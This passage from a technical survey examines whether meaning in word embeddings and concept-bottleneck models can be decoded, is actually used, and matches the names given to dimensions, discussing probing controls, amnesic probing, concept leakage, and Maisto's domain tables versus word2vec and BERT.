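The scores for word length are less certain to carry over. BERT splits rare words, which tend to be long, into fragments, so the average of the fragments' vectors may contain traces of a word's length. GloVe has one vector per word, so it might give a lower score. But its vectors could still predict length, because short words tend to be frequent and frequency affects word vectors. Neither paper tested a second model or a later layer of BERT.

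Researchers can guard against such traces. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studies whether the vectors of a small language model reveal a word's WordNet category. Its two controls are a probe that sees only surface facts, such as frequency, length and vector size, and random sets of words that match each category on these facts. A probe that beats both controls must be using something beyond these surface facts, though it may still be using general similarity.

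### Properties that cut across similarity

The best reply to the neighbours explanation is the comparison of classifiers with whole-vector similarity in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*. Sommerauer and Fokkens trained the classifiers on word2vec vectors, leaving out one word at a time for testing. The similarity method averaged the vectors of words known to have a property and assigned the property to the words closest to this average. The last column below shows the F1 from always answering "yes", calculated from their numbers of examples.

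| | Similarity only | Best classifier | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in cooking | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Dangerous | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Has wheels | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Made of wood | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Yellow | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

"Dangerous" is the most informative case, because crowd workers had checked the examples and many of the harmless things resembled dangerous ones. Most of the dangerous things were weapons, yet the classifiers also correctly labelled cocaine and the rhinoceros as dangerous, and the giraffe and the zebra as harmless. A single neighbourhood of dangerous things can't explain this, but several small ones might, since a classifier can learn that drugs, guns and certain large animals all count. The classifiers also beat answering "yes" every time by only 0.10.

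The other rows need more caution. Wheeled things are mostly vehicles, so similarity does nearly as well as a classifier, although only the classifiers correctly classified a sled as having no wheels and a unicycle as having one. The score for wood is probably inflated, because many of the non-wooden things were animals and food, and a classifier could succeed by recognising those.

One result favours the neighbours explanation. Sommerauer and Fokkens trained classifiers on words that are only animals or only foods, then tested them on words like "chicken" and "rabbit", which can be both. The classifiers recognised animals well (0.88) but food poorly (0.36), and generally found only a word's dominant sense. The training foods included no meat, so the examples may have been inadequate for learning what edible animals have in common with bread. Sommerauer and Fokkens call their results preliminary.

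### Decodable is not the same as used

A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the vector, but a program that takes the vector as input may still ignore that property. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, and that accuracy doesn't show which direction the model uses, if any. It defines "encodes" so that a model encodes a property only if the model uses that property. Pimentel and colleagues require only that the information is present, so some disputes about what vectors encode are about the meaning of "encode".

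Asking whether a property is used makes sense only for a particular program that reads the GloVe vectors, because a table of vectors doesn't use anything by itself. Zhao and colleagues, for example, tested a pronoun-resolution program with and without the gender coordinate.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from the vectors, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer, which had been right 94% of the time with the original vectors. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

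| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe can predict fairly well whether a word starts a phrase (always guessing the more common answer would be right 59% of the time), but the word-prediction layer does not rely on that information. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removing a property harmed word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result applies only to the final step.

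Erasing a property can also remove more than intended. Erasing part of speech removed 264 directions, some of which surely carried other information. To check how much this mattered, the team gave the correct part of speech back to the model and retrained the last step. Accuracy recovered fully, which suggests that most of the drop in accuracy came from losing part of speech itself.

The same gap appears in a newer model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that the components a truth probe weighted most in one of Google's Gemma models were mostly not the ones the model's answers were sensitive to.

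Researchers can also add a property. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a direction such as soft–hard to a model's internal vectors for a word, then tests which of two opposites the model associates with that word. It also measures changes on 31 other scales, which no probe score does. These measurements matter because a direction that makes a word "harder" and also shifts it on many unrelated scales does not represent hardness alone.

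Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, used interventions to study a question close to the one about neighbours. They told four language models, for example, that dogs are "daxable" and asked whether corgis are. Since the property is made up, the models could not recall the answer. The models extended the property to members of the category and not to other things in 79 to 90% of cases, but they were also more likely to extend it to similar things, whether or not these belonged to the category. The researchers then located the part of the internal vectors that controls the answer and found that it reflected both category and similarity, so the two may not be separable in these models.

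### What would settle the question

A decisive test would need cases where the two explanations, neighbours and properties, predict different results. One could train a probe for "dangerous" on weapons, drugs and tools, with confirmed harmless examples of each, and test it only on animals. If it separated tigers from zebras, it could not be relying on resemblance to dangerous animals in its training data. The test would have to score that property alone, with controls that keep the property equally common and match words for length and frequency. Repeating it on GloVe and word2vec would show whether the answer depends on BERT.

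Some properties go together too closely for such a split. For these cases, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, predict the vector from the properties, then leave out one property at a time. If leaving out "has wings" doesn't worsen the prediction as long as "is a bird" remains, "has wings" adds nothing beyond the category. In BERT, they found that grammar and word identity each contributed something the other properties didn't. They note that the method is observational and can't show what a model does with the information.

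Showing that a program uses a property in a word vector requires an intervention. For example, one could remove the direction for danger and check whether the program's answers about danger change more than they do after removing a random direction, while its answers about size or habitat stay the same. If the answers about danger do not change, the vector may well contain the property, but it would be a mistake to use it to explain what that program does.

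## Does a dimension named in advance hold what its name says?

Researchers control for the ways a probe can score well without finding the property it was trained to predict, and dimensions named in advance need checks too. If researchers name a dimension FOOD before training, we know what they wanted it to record, but its values after training may record something else. A word can score high because it merely appears near food words or is spelled the same as one, or because the dimension also holds information unrelated to food.

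### Appearing near a word and having the thing

A score in Maisto's body-part table records that two words appear together, even in a denial. "Ducks have legs" and "Snakes have no legs" add the same amount to the column "leg", because in both sentences the animal and "legs" are two links apart. A reader who took the column to mean "has legs" would wrongly conclude that snakes have them. A low score doesn't establish that an animal lacks a body part either, since writers have little reason to mention a part that everyone knows it has.

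Maisto accurately describes the table as relating nouns that appear near the same body part. The published similarities show that these relations can follow anatomy only loosely.

| | Animals table | Body-part table |
|---|---|---|
| hornet and bee | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| hornet and butterfly | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| hornet and eagle | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| crow and eagle | 0.62 | 0.23 |

The hornet's body-part row is barely closer to the bee's than to the eagle's. The ox has a similarity of 0.27 with the snake in this table, but only 0.19 with the cow and 0.07 with the giraffe.

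Maisto found that similarities from the small tables fluctuate too much to use alone, so he combined them with similarities from the general table, giving the general ones a third of the weight. To decide whether an ox has horns, Maisto compared it with five horned animals and with the remaining reference animals. A score of about 0.7 was enough to assign a feature, and the ox scored 3.19 for having horns and −0.39 for being poisonous. Both answers are correct, so the tables contain some anatomical information. But the method compares whole rows, and Maisto did not test whether values in the "horn" column are high for horned animals and low for others.

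The food table has a similar problem. Maisto intended it to group animals by diet, but suggests it also helped group the farm animals, because people eat them. A chicken can therefore score high under a food it eats or under one that cooks serve with it.

### One spelling, several meanings

"Delfino" can mean a dolphin or the heir to the French throne. To see which meaning each table reflects, Maisto took the 20 words most similar to "delfino" in the general table, added the five words most similar to each of those, and used a program to sort the resulting network into groups. Maisto then did the same with the table whose columns are nouns for people.

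In the general table, two groups contained animals, such as "whale" and "turtle", and four related to the heir, with words like "king" and "son". In the table of human nouns, the animals almost disappeared. "Peacock" remained, through its link to "delfinio", which is a plant or an ancient Greek building. Maisto thinks "delfinio" probably appeared because of typing errors in the corpus.

A controlled dictionary can therefore bring out one sense of an ambiguous row word, but it helps less with an ambiguous column word. In Italian, "delfino" means both "dolphin" and "dauphin". If it is on the list of animals, sentences that use it for the French heir also add to an animal column, and "king" may score high there.

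When dimensions are learned, an ambiguous word can also affect its neighbours. *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, which ties GloVe's dimensions to thesaurus groups, reports that the 20 highest words in its TASTE dimension include "warsaw", "kraków" and "katarzyna". The paper attributes this to the word "polish". Training raises the value of "polish" in that dimension because the word can mean refinement. But its vector also reflects texts about Poland, and GloVe gives words that occur in those texts similar values.

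"Culture" may have had the same effect, because the top 20 also include "przeworsk", "cucuteni" and "plaquemine", all names of archaeological cultures. The dimension's name is also ambiguous. The list has "aesthetic", "elegance" and "connoisseur" but no flavours, so a reader who expected "sour" and "sweet" would misunderstand even the words that belong there.

The team looked for poor examples like this one and says most dimensions they inspected were much better. FOOD, for instance, has "meal", "dishes" and "bread" at the top. Even on the good dimensions, some high-ranking words are only associated with the concept. "Karate" ranks high on TEACHING, presumably because people teach it, and "hemings" ranks high on PATERNITY, probably because of the dispute over whether Thomas Jefferson fathered Sally Hemings's children.

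### Information beyond the name

A dimension may fit its name and still carry other information. Researchers have studied this mostly in concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts from an input and then base their answer on those predictions. For example, a model may score a photograph of a bird for "has a red wing" and "has a long beak", then use the scores to predict the species. If the scores reveal more about the answer than the true concept labels would, researchers call the extra information leakage.

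Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with pictures of handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5, then trained a network to score the remaining pictures for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct label was always "no", so the labels contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network was given only the two scores and trained to predict whether the digit was odd or even. Without leakage, it would have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

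This happened because the scores were probabilities. A picture that looks somewhat like a 4 gets a higher score than one that looks nothing like it, even if neither is a 4, so the scores preserve some of the differences between pictures. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the direction in which the pictures varied most, and that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. The first network had finished training before the second task began, so it was not trained to record this information. Concepts defined by random cuts through the data also leaked information, and the leakage grew with the number of concepts.

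Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, explain why this matters with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. If its score for tumour grade also encodes whether the cancer has spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade. They proposed measuring leakage with mutual information, and Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, use this version for each concept:

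leakage = max(0, I(ĉ; y)/H(y) − I(c; y)/H(y))

Here ĉ is the model's score for the concept, c is the true label and y is the final answer. The first fraction is the share of the uncertainty about y removed by knowing the score, and the second is the share removed by knowing the label. In the digit experiment the second fraction is zero, so any information in the scores about whether a digit is odd or even counts as leakage.

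Alshami and colleagues found that graded scores leak more than yes/no values, and that even a model that predicts its concepts accurately can leak. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates this with a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its concept "young", because the team name helps it recognise men.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such information in a standard collection of bird photographs. The best classifier they trained on the concepts that people had marked in each photograph identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, while widely used concept models exceed 70%. Part of this gap may be harmless, since only one person labelled each photograph and yes/no labels leave out visible detail. But when they made a model compute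 its features from small patches of the image, the accuracy that a classifier could recover from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, so most of the extra information had come from features that covered more of the picture.

Even the scores computed from small patches did not always match their names. The scores for wing and tail concepts often relied on the bird's head. The usual training labels encourage this, because every photograph of a species gets the same labels, whether or not the tail is visible. A model can then predict the tail label by recognising the species from its head.

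*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful. If the list of concepts is incomplete, a model limited to it can't be accurate. In one experiment with 22 bird concepts, such a model identified 47.6% of the birds. Adding 500 unlabelled units raised this to 73.3%, and the model predicted the concepts about as well as before. On average, 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted units for each species were the same as in the limited model, nearly the same overlap as between two training runs of the limited model.

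This worked only with an extra training loss that rewards correct answers when the true concept values replace the predicted ones. Without it, the overlap was 2.0. These results are good evidence that the model uses the concepts sensibly, but they do not measure how much extra information the 22 named scores carry. In a simpler experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled unit to hold a missing concept and found that the named units still carried information about concepts other than their own.

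### Leakage in word embeddings

Imparting probably produces something similar. It has no final answer to predict, but GloVe's objective rewards any information that helps reproduce the co-occurrence counts. All 300 dimensions have thesaurus names, so this information has to go into named dimensions.

Dimensions named after ideas can also hold grammatical information. A thesaurus groups words by idea, and "walking" and "walked" express the same idea. Yet the imparted vectors solve 63.5% of grammatical analogies, such as "dancing is to danced as walking is to what?", compared with 64.1% for ordinary GloVe. The vectors must record tense and number to solve these, and the only dimensions available have names like FOOD and JUDGMENT. Gonen and Goldberg looked for the reverse case, in which information about gender lies outside the dimension reserved for it.

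Espinosa Zarlenga's argument also applies here. Three hundred thesaurus groups can't cover everything a word vector has to record, so including some unnamed dimensions might help keep other information out of the named ones. Hurtado Bodell and colleagues named only one of their 100 dimensions but did not test whether it was free of other information.

The leakage formula can't be applied directly here because most words have no true label. The thesaurus lists "polish" under TASTE but doesn't give the score "Warsaw" should have on that dimension. Someone would first have to collect ratings of how strongly each word relates to each dimension's name.

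A count table differs more from a bottleneck model, because no training process can store extra information in its columns. But the digit experiment shows that a classifier can exploit a graded score even when the score was not optimized to be useful. The values under "fin" reflect the subjects people write about as well as anatomy, and a classifier can use both.

The text embeddings of Sun and colleagues are the closest parallel, because their small networks predict yes/no answers much as a bottleneck model predicts its concepts. Converting predictions to yes or no should reduce leakage, and Parisini and colleagues consider leakage impossible in models that do this and also train their two parts separately. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes/no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digit pictures. An embedding with thousands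 of predicted answers might therefore compare texts well even if many answers did not match their questions. Replacing the questions with random yes/no splits of the dense space would show how much of the performance depends on the questions.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a related control. It gives each training picture the concept labels of another picture and retrains the model. With ten equally common classes, accuracy should fall to 10% if the model relies on what the concepts mean. The accuracy of one model that uses graded concept scores stayed well above 10%.

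The equivalent test for imparting would be to assign the thesaurus words to random groups and train again. If the new vectors solved analogies equally well, analogy performance would not show whether the original names were accurate.

### What people recognise

The team that developed imparting ran a word intrusion test on GloVe and the imparted version, with one five-word question for each of the 300 dimensions in each embedding. Five people answered all 600 questions in shuffled order, without knowing which embedding each question came from.

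They found an average of 28% of the intruders for GloVe and 71% for the imparted version, where guessing would find 20%. If people either recognise the intruder or guess at random, they recognised it on about 10% of the GloVe dimensions and 63% of the imparted ones. Individual results ranged from 26% to 32% for GloVe and from 57% to 81% for the imparted version, so the improvement is clearly real.

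The size of the improvement is harder to interpret because the four high-scoring words may come from the thesaurus group itself. Training gives those words high scores, and people would find them easy to group even if the embedding had learned nothing else. Gupta and Rao avoided a similar problem by removing their planted category words from the vocabulary before their intrusion test.

The choice of intruder also matters, since an obscure word may stand out just because it is obscure. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) therefore used intruders that ranked in the bottom half of the dimension being tested and in the top 10% of some other dimension. The only criterion given for intruders in the imparting test is that they had low values.

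Results also depend on the judge. Musil and Mareček gave their questions to language models, repeating each one five times so that the intruder appeared in every position. GPT-3.5's results agreed with their human judges'. A larger model scored significantly higher on the axes found by independent component analysis (ICA) but about the same on the original word2vec axes. The ICA axes had not changed, so the test partly measures the judge's ability to see a connection.

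### How the interpretability score works

Şenel and colleagues raised another objection, which is that word intrusion only gives a yes or no for each dimension. Their comparison with 110 word categories gives an automatic score instead. The imparting team modified it so that a dimension can also get credit for capturing part of a category. For the high end of dimension i and category j, the score is

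score(i, j) = max over n of |Sⱼ ∩ Vᵢ(λn)| / n × 100

Sⱼ is the set of words in the category, and Vᵢ(λn) is the set of the λn words with the highest values on the dimension. The team set λ to 5 and varied n from a chosen minimum up to the size of the category. They calculated the same score for the words with the lowest values, kept the higher of the two scores, and then kept the best result over all 110 categories. The embedding's score is the average over all dimensions.

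Suppose a category contains ten birds and the minimum for n is 5. At n = 5, the program checks the top 25 words. If four of them are birds, the score is 4/5 × 100, or 80. At n = 10, it checks the top 50, and if six are birds, the score is 60. The dimension gets the higher of these, 80, unless another value of n or another category gives a higher score.

The printed formula can give scores above 100 because it counts every category word among the top words but divides by n, which can be smaller than the number of words in the category. For example, if n = 5 and eight of the ten birds are among the top 25 words, the score is 8/5 × 100, or 160. It is therefore unsafe to read a score of 65 as "65% interpretable".

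A control in the same paper raises a more serious doubt. The team projected the GloVe vectors onto 300 randomly chosen words, so each new dimension measures similarity to one of them. The table also gives the scores for the projection onto thesaurus averages described earlier.

| | Minimum n = 5 | Minimum n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 29.2 | 19.2 |
| Projected onto random words | 47.6 | 33.8 |
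| Projected onto thesaurus averages | 65.0 | 54.0 |
| Imparting | 65.2 | 45.9 |

Random words alone produce about half of imparting's gain over GloVe. This makes sense because words similar to a given word are likely to share a category, and each dimension is scored on whichever of the 110 categories fits it best. The random projections did badly on analogies and word similarity, so they are not a good substitute for imparting, but they show that a dimension can score well without anyone choosing a concept for it.

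### Why neither test checks the name

Shuffling the names of the 300 imparted dimensions, so that FOOD became WARFARE and WARFARE became TASTE, would change neither test result, because people in the intrusion test never see the names and the interpretability score never uses them. Suppose the intrusion question for TASTE showed "polish", "kraków", "katarzyna" and "warsaw" with the intruder "algorithm". People would easily find the intruder, and the dimension would count as interpretable even though it was about Poland rather than taste.

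Both tests also cover only the ends of a dimension. The team restricted its interpretability tests to the 50,000 most frequent words. An intrusion question uses four of the words with the highest values, and the automatic score uses at most about 450 words at each end for a category of average size. Most words lie in between, and a program that uses the vectors still reads their values. Neither test measures whether a word in the middle of FOOD has more to do with food than one slightly below it.

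Templeton came closer to testing names by giving people the names as hints, which produced a small but statistically significant gain in accuracy (p = 0.04). But people saw either the correct name or none, so the study didn't measure how much seeing another dimension's name would hurt accuracy. A hint may help even when it is only loosely related to the words, as "shall" is to "henceforth" and "hereby".

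### Tests that would check the name

Blind naming would test the names directly. People could look at a dimension's high-scoring words, write down their own name for it, and then choose from five names, one of them the assigned name. They would write first because someone who sees Warsaw and Kraków might choose TASTE only because "Poland" is not on the list. The four people who named Maisto's animal groups named groups of rows rather than columns.

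The test should use words that training did not push towards the named dimension. Researchers could leave out a fifth of each thesaurus group, train on the rest, and then check how the omitted words score. A word left out of FOOD should score higher on FOOD than most other words of similar frequency do, and higher on FOOD than on most other dimensions. The second comparison would reveal swapped names. Hurtado Bodell and colleagues have already scored words outside their anchor lists for gender and sentiment, and the same method would work for 300 concepts.

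To test the middle of a dimension, researchers could draw words from its whole range and ask people how strongly each relates to the name. The sample should include ambiguous words, with each sense rated separately, so that a high value for "polish" does not count as a success if it comes from texts about Poland. The ratings would also provide the true labels for the leakage formula. Researchers could then test whether a word's value on FOOD predicts its tense or frequency better than its food rating does.

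Readers can check a count table against the sentences behind its scores. They could take the words with the highest scores under "fin", sample the sentences behind each score, and mark whether each sentence implies that the thing has fins. The share of sentences that do would measure how well the column supports the reading "has fins". It is just as important to include things known to lack fins, and an empty cell in feature norms does not confirm that a thing lacks the feature.

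## What fixing the dimensions costs in accuracy and coverage

An accurately named dimension may still be less useful for a task than one nobody can name. No list of dimensions covers everything, so people who choose them in advance may miss distinctions that a trained embedding would have picked up. Still, the published results show little loss. Maisto's domain tables beat word2vec and BERT on two tasks about animals, and GloVe did about as well when its dimensions had thesaurus names as when they did not. Whether the loss is really this small depends on what the researchers compared.

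### Sorting 131 animals

For the first task, Maisto took the rows for 131 animal nouns from the seven tables chosen to describe animals. Maisto compressed each row to 200 numbers, joined the seven rows for each noun into one row of 1,400 numbers, and calculated the cosine for every pair of animals. A program then treated the cosines as the strengths of links in a network and searched for groups of animals that are more strongly linked to each other than expected from each animal's total link strength.

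It found 18 groups. One contained birds, and another contained insects, spiders and other invertebrates. Some groups followed common knowledge instead of zoology, such as farm animals, pack animals and African animals. Whales, dolphins, alligators and turtles formed a group separate from the fish. Maisto attributes this to the tables for locations and movement verbs, since these animals share words like "sea" and "swim".

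Maisto sorted the same nouns with a ready-made Italian word2vec embedding and an Italian version of BERT. He also asked GPT-4, then a leading language model, to sort them. Four people chose the most probable name for each group, and an animal counted as correct if it was related to that name in any way. Precision is the share of animals counted as correct.

| | Groups | Animals per group | Precision |
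|---|---|---|---|
| Domain tables | 18 | 7.3 | 0.80 |
| word2vec | 38 | 3.4 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 26.2 | 0.77 |

BERT split the animals into 75 groups, mostly pairs, and Maisto reports no precision for these groups. GPT-4 grouped the trout with land mammals, and the bee and the antelope with water animals. GPT-4 made these errors in 2024 or earlier, and much stronger models have since replaced it, so its score is only of historical interest.

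Precision is hard to compare when the number of groups differs. A program would score 1.0 by giving every animal its own group or by putting them all in one group called "animals". People name a group after some of its members, so even an arbitrary group of three gets at least a third right, which favors small groups. Word2vec had smaller groups than the domain tables and still scored lower, so the tables probably did sort these animals better. The tables' lead over GPT-4 is about four animals, which is too few to rank the two. The marking was also generous, since it counted the hedgehog and the rabbit as correct in the group named "rodents", though neither is a rodent.

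### What the sorting leaves open

The 0.80 score is for the compressed vectors, whose columns have no names. Only the division into seven subjects remained from the fixed dimensions. Maisto did not report a score for the original columns, which might have sorted the animals better or worse.

A cosine over the combined rows gives more weight to tables with larger values, even when every table has the same number of columns. If two animals' rows have norm 10 in the body-part table and norm 1 in the food table, body parts can contribute up to 100 to their dot product and food at most 1. Rescaling the rows first would prevent this, but Maisto does not mention doing so.

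The systems also learned from different texts. The tables come from the Paisà corpus, which has about 250 million words in 380,000 documents, some 260,000 of them from Wikipedia, according to its publisher, Eurac Research. BERT was trained on 13.1 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks), roughly 50 times as many, according to *Italian BERT*, the model's description page on Hugging Face. More text therefore doesn't explain why the tables did better. Their text may have been more suitable, though, since an encyclopedia has many sentences about where animals live and what they eat. This is less of a concern in the comparison with BERT, because Maisto computed BERT's animal vectors from Wikipedia articles.

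Maisto also picked the seven tables with animals in mind, whereas the word2vec vectors were made for general use. That is a legitimate advantage, since choosing relevant dimensions is the point of the method. But the tables also differ from word2vec in other ways (they use parsed sentences, counts instead of learned values, and 1,400 numbers instead of 300), so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from choosing relevant dimensions.

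Two simple controls would help show whether selection by subject explains the results. The first is the general table, which has the same corpus, parser and scoring but no selection by subject. Maisto planned to test "a single generic matrix" in the second task, but the published comparison uses word2vec and BERT, and Maisto reports no score for the general table in either task. The second control, which Maisto did not try, is to draw seven random lists of the same sizes from the general table's columns, match them for word frequency, and sort the animals again. If the random lists also reached 0.80, the subjects of Maisto's lists would not explain the result.

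An earlier method with named columns shows why the control is needed. Gabrilovich and Markovitch used Wikipedia articles as dimensions and attributed their good results to each article describing a concept. Stein (2009), in *Collection-Relative Representations*, calls this the concept hypothesis and treats their method as one case of a broader family that represents a text by comparing it with every document in a reference collection. Stein lists their correlations with human ratings for pairs of news articles, which were 0.72 with Wikipedia and 0.69 with a web directory, compared with 0.60 for latent semantic indexing, the document-search form of LSA. Anderka and Stein, in *The ESA retrieval model revisited*, later analysed which properties affect the method's performance and concluded that the concept hypothesis "does not hold". The method worked well, but not because of what its column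 names stood for, and the same could be true of a dictionary of body parts.

### Assigning features to 67 animals

The second task was to produce descriptions from the tables. Maisto began with 47 familiar animals, called prototypes, from DUAL-PECCS, a system that stores descriptions of typical examples of concepts. Maisto then listed 89 features, most of them from the McRae norms, and noted which prototypes have each one. The features are grouped into families, and each family uses one table. For example, "lives in the savanna" uses the locations table and "has horns" uses the body-part table. The method takes five steps to decide whether a new animal has a feature.

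1. For each prototype, find its similarity to the new animal in the feature's table (S) and in the general table (G), and compute (2S + G)/3.
2. Express the results as percentages of their total. With 47 prototypes, the average is about 2.1.
3. Find the average percentage for the prototypes that have the feature (R) and for those that don't (U).
4. Count the prototypes that have the feature and whose percentage is above a threshold, CK. Take the logarithm of this count, using the total number of prototypes with the feature as the base. The result is the centrality, C.
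5. Compute the association index F = R − U + C, and assign the feature if F is above a second threshold, PK.

Maisto's worked example is the ox. Five prototypes have horns.

| | Similarity to "ox" | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| deer | 0.56 | 6.72 |
| rhinoceros | 0.45 | 5.10 |
| bull | 0.37 | 4.48 |
| cow | 0.19 | 3.43 |
| giraffe | 0.07 | 1.38 |

The five percentages average 4.22, and those of the hornless prototypes average 1.72. Three of the five are above 3.9, the value of CK that worked best, and the logarithm of 3 to base 5 is 0.68. The index is therefore

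F = 4.22 − 1.72 + 0.68 = 3.18

or 3.19 in Maisto's table, presumably because of rounding. The best value of PK was 0.71, so the ox gets its horns. For "has poison", the prototypes are the bee, the snake, the python, the spider and the frog. Their average is 1.62 against 2.01 for the others, and none is above 3.9, so Maisto sets C to zero and the index is −0.39.

The example also shows some weaknesses. The list of poisonous prototypes wrongly includes pythons, which have no venom, and more text would not correct this mistake. Because the logarithm of 1 is zero, having one very close prototype adds no more to C than having none. Even the feature scores are not based on fixed domains alone, because the general table also affects them. In the body-part table, the cow's similarity to the ox is only half the bull's, but the general table raises the cow's percentage to about three quarters of the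 bull's.

Maisto tested the method on 67 other animals. Recall is the share of an animal's true features that the method finds. F1 combines recall with precision as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R now stands for recall.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain tables | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| word2vec | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| BERT | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

The tables' advantage is almost entirely in recall. About three quarters of the features that each of the three systems assigns are correct, but the tables find many more of the correct features. The wasp had the best result, with 17 correct features, two wrong and four missing. Among the feature families, category (such as mammal or fish) had an F1 of 0.85 and number of legs 0.84, while size, which has no dictionary, had the lowest at 0.49.

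### How fair the feature test was

Maisto tried many values of CK and PK and reports the best result without holding back any of the 67 animals for a final test, so the 0.68 is somewhat optimistic. The effect is probably small, because Maisto tuned only two thresholds on nearly 6,000 decisions about animals and features. Maisto also tuned the thresholds separately for word2vec and BERT, so those models had the same advantage.

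The formula favors systems whose similarities vary widely, as they do in the count tables, where the ox scores from 0.02 with the bee to 0.56 with the deer. Maisto noticed in the first task that BERT's similarities fell in a narrow range. If, for illustration, they all lay between 0.7 and 0.9 and averaged 0.8, the total for 47 prototypes would be 37.6, and every percentage would fall between 1.9 and 2.4. R and U could then hardly differ, even if BERT ranked the prototypes perfectly. Rescaling each system's similarities to the same range first would have removed this handicap.

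The test also left out the strongest competing method, a trained probe. Researchers who recover meaning after training usually fit a probe rather than rely on raw cosines, and Chersoni and colleagues got some of their best predictions of human ratings from BERT. Such a probe could be trained on Maisto's 47 prototypes with their 89 features, then applied to the same 67 animals. Forty-seven words are few for fitting a probe, but the domain tables relied on the same 47. Without that comparison, the results show that selected tables beat unselected cosines, but leave open whether fixing meaning in advance beats recovering it.

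Maisto repeated both tasks with vehicles. The sorting program divided 40 of them into five groups, for air, water, public transport, personal use and work, and the only error Maisto mentions is an amphibious vehicle among the aircraft. GPT-4 classed a frigate and a submarine as aircraft. The feature task used 13 vehicles as prototypes for the other 27, with 30 features, and F1 was 0.67 (precision 0.83, recall 0.57). So the method is not limited to animals, but there are no word2vec or BERT scores for vehicles, and someone again chose seven tables to suit the subject.

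### GloVe with and without names

The imparting experiments come closer to measuring what is lost by fixing the dimensions. *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* compares two versions of GloVe trained on the same text with the same settings. The only difference is that one has an extra term in its training objective that ties each dimension to a thesaurus group. The table below also includes word2vec.

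| | GloVe | Imparted GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity (average correlation, 13 lists) | 0.552 | 0.579 | 0.614 |
| Semantic analogies | 78.9% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Grammatical analogies | 64.1% | 63.5% | 66.1% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 72.6% or 77.3% | 78.3% | 77.9% |

Naming the dimensions apparently didn't reduce accuracy here, and on word similarity the imparted vectors did better than GloVe on 12 of the 13 lists. But the imparted version also learned from a thesaurus. The two largest gains were on lists of verb pairs, where knowing which verbs are near-synonyms should help. Researchers had already improved embeddings by adding information from thesauruses and similar resources without naming any dimensions. The difference between the two versions of GloVe therefore combines the gain from the extra information with any loss from naming the dimensions, so the gain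 could hide a real loss.

Accuracy on the 8,783 semantic analogy questions rose by only one percentage point, or about 90 more correct answers. The team highlights the 110 questions made up entirely of thesaurus words, where accuracy rose from 77.3% to 83.6%, a gain of seven questions, all about family relations. But the gain across all 1,635 questions with at least one thesaurus word was only about five, so, unexpectedly, some 85 of the 90 came from questions without any. The thesaurus may have helped with those indirectly, but two runs of ordinary GloVe might also differ by as much, and the paper does not report repeated runs.

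For the sentiment test, the team represented each film review by the average of its word vectors and trained a classifier on 6,558 reviews to tell positive from negative. In the main comparison, GloVe scored 72.62% on 1,743 test reviews and imparted GloVe scored 78.31%. But in a later table comparing vector lengths, GloVe scored 77.34% and imparted GloVe 78.26% with the same 300 dimensions. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

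The higher GloVe figure, 77.34%, is more plausible. In the same later table, GloVe scored 77.51% with 200 dimensions and 77.28% with 400, and there is no obvious reason for accuracy to drop five points in between. If the higher figure is right, imparting led to about 16 more reviews being classified correctly, rather than about 100. A difference of 16 could easily disappear with another sample of reviews, so the safest reading is that naming the dimensions neither helped nor hurt sentiment classification.

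In the later table, imparted GloVe solved 77.6% of the semantic analogies with 200 named dimensions and 81.0% with 400. Ordinary GloVe improved just as much, so the gain comes from longer vectors and not from more names. The imparted version's interpretability score fell from 69.9 to 61.8. To fill 400 dimensions, the team had to accept groups with as few as 36 words, compared with a minimum of 76 for 200 dimensions.

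Other readable embeddings in the same comparison lost far more accuracy. SPINE, which converts finished vectors into sparse codes, solved 12.6% of all the analogies, and another kind of sparse code solved 54.5%, compared with 71.2% for imparted GloVe. SPINE's result may be unfairly low, because its makers used a vocabulary of 15,000 words and this comparison used 287,847. Still, recovering readable dimensions after training can also reduce accuracy.

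### The same names, added afterwards

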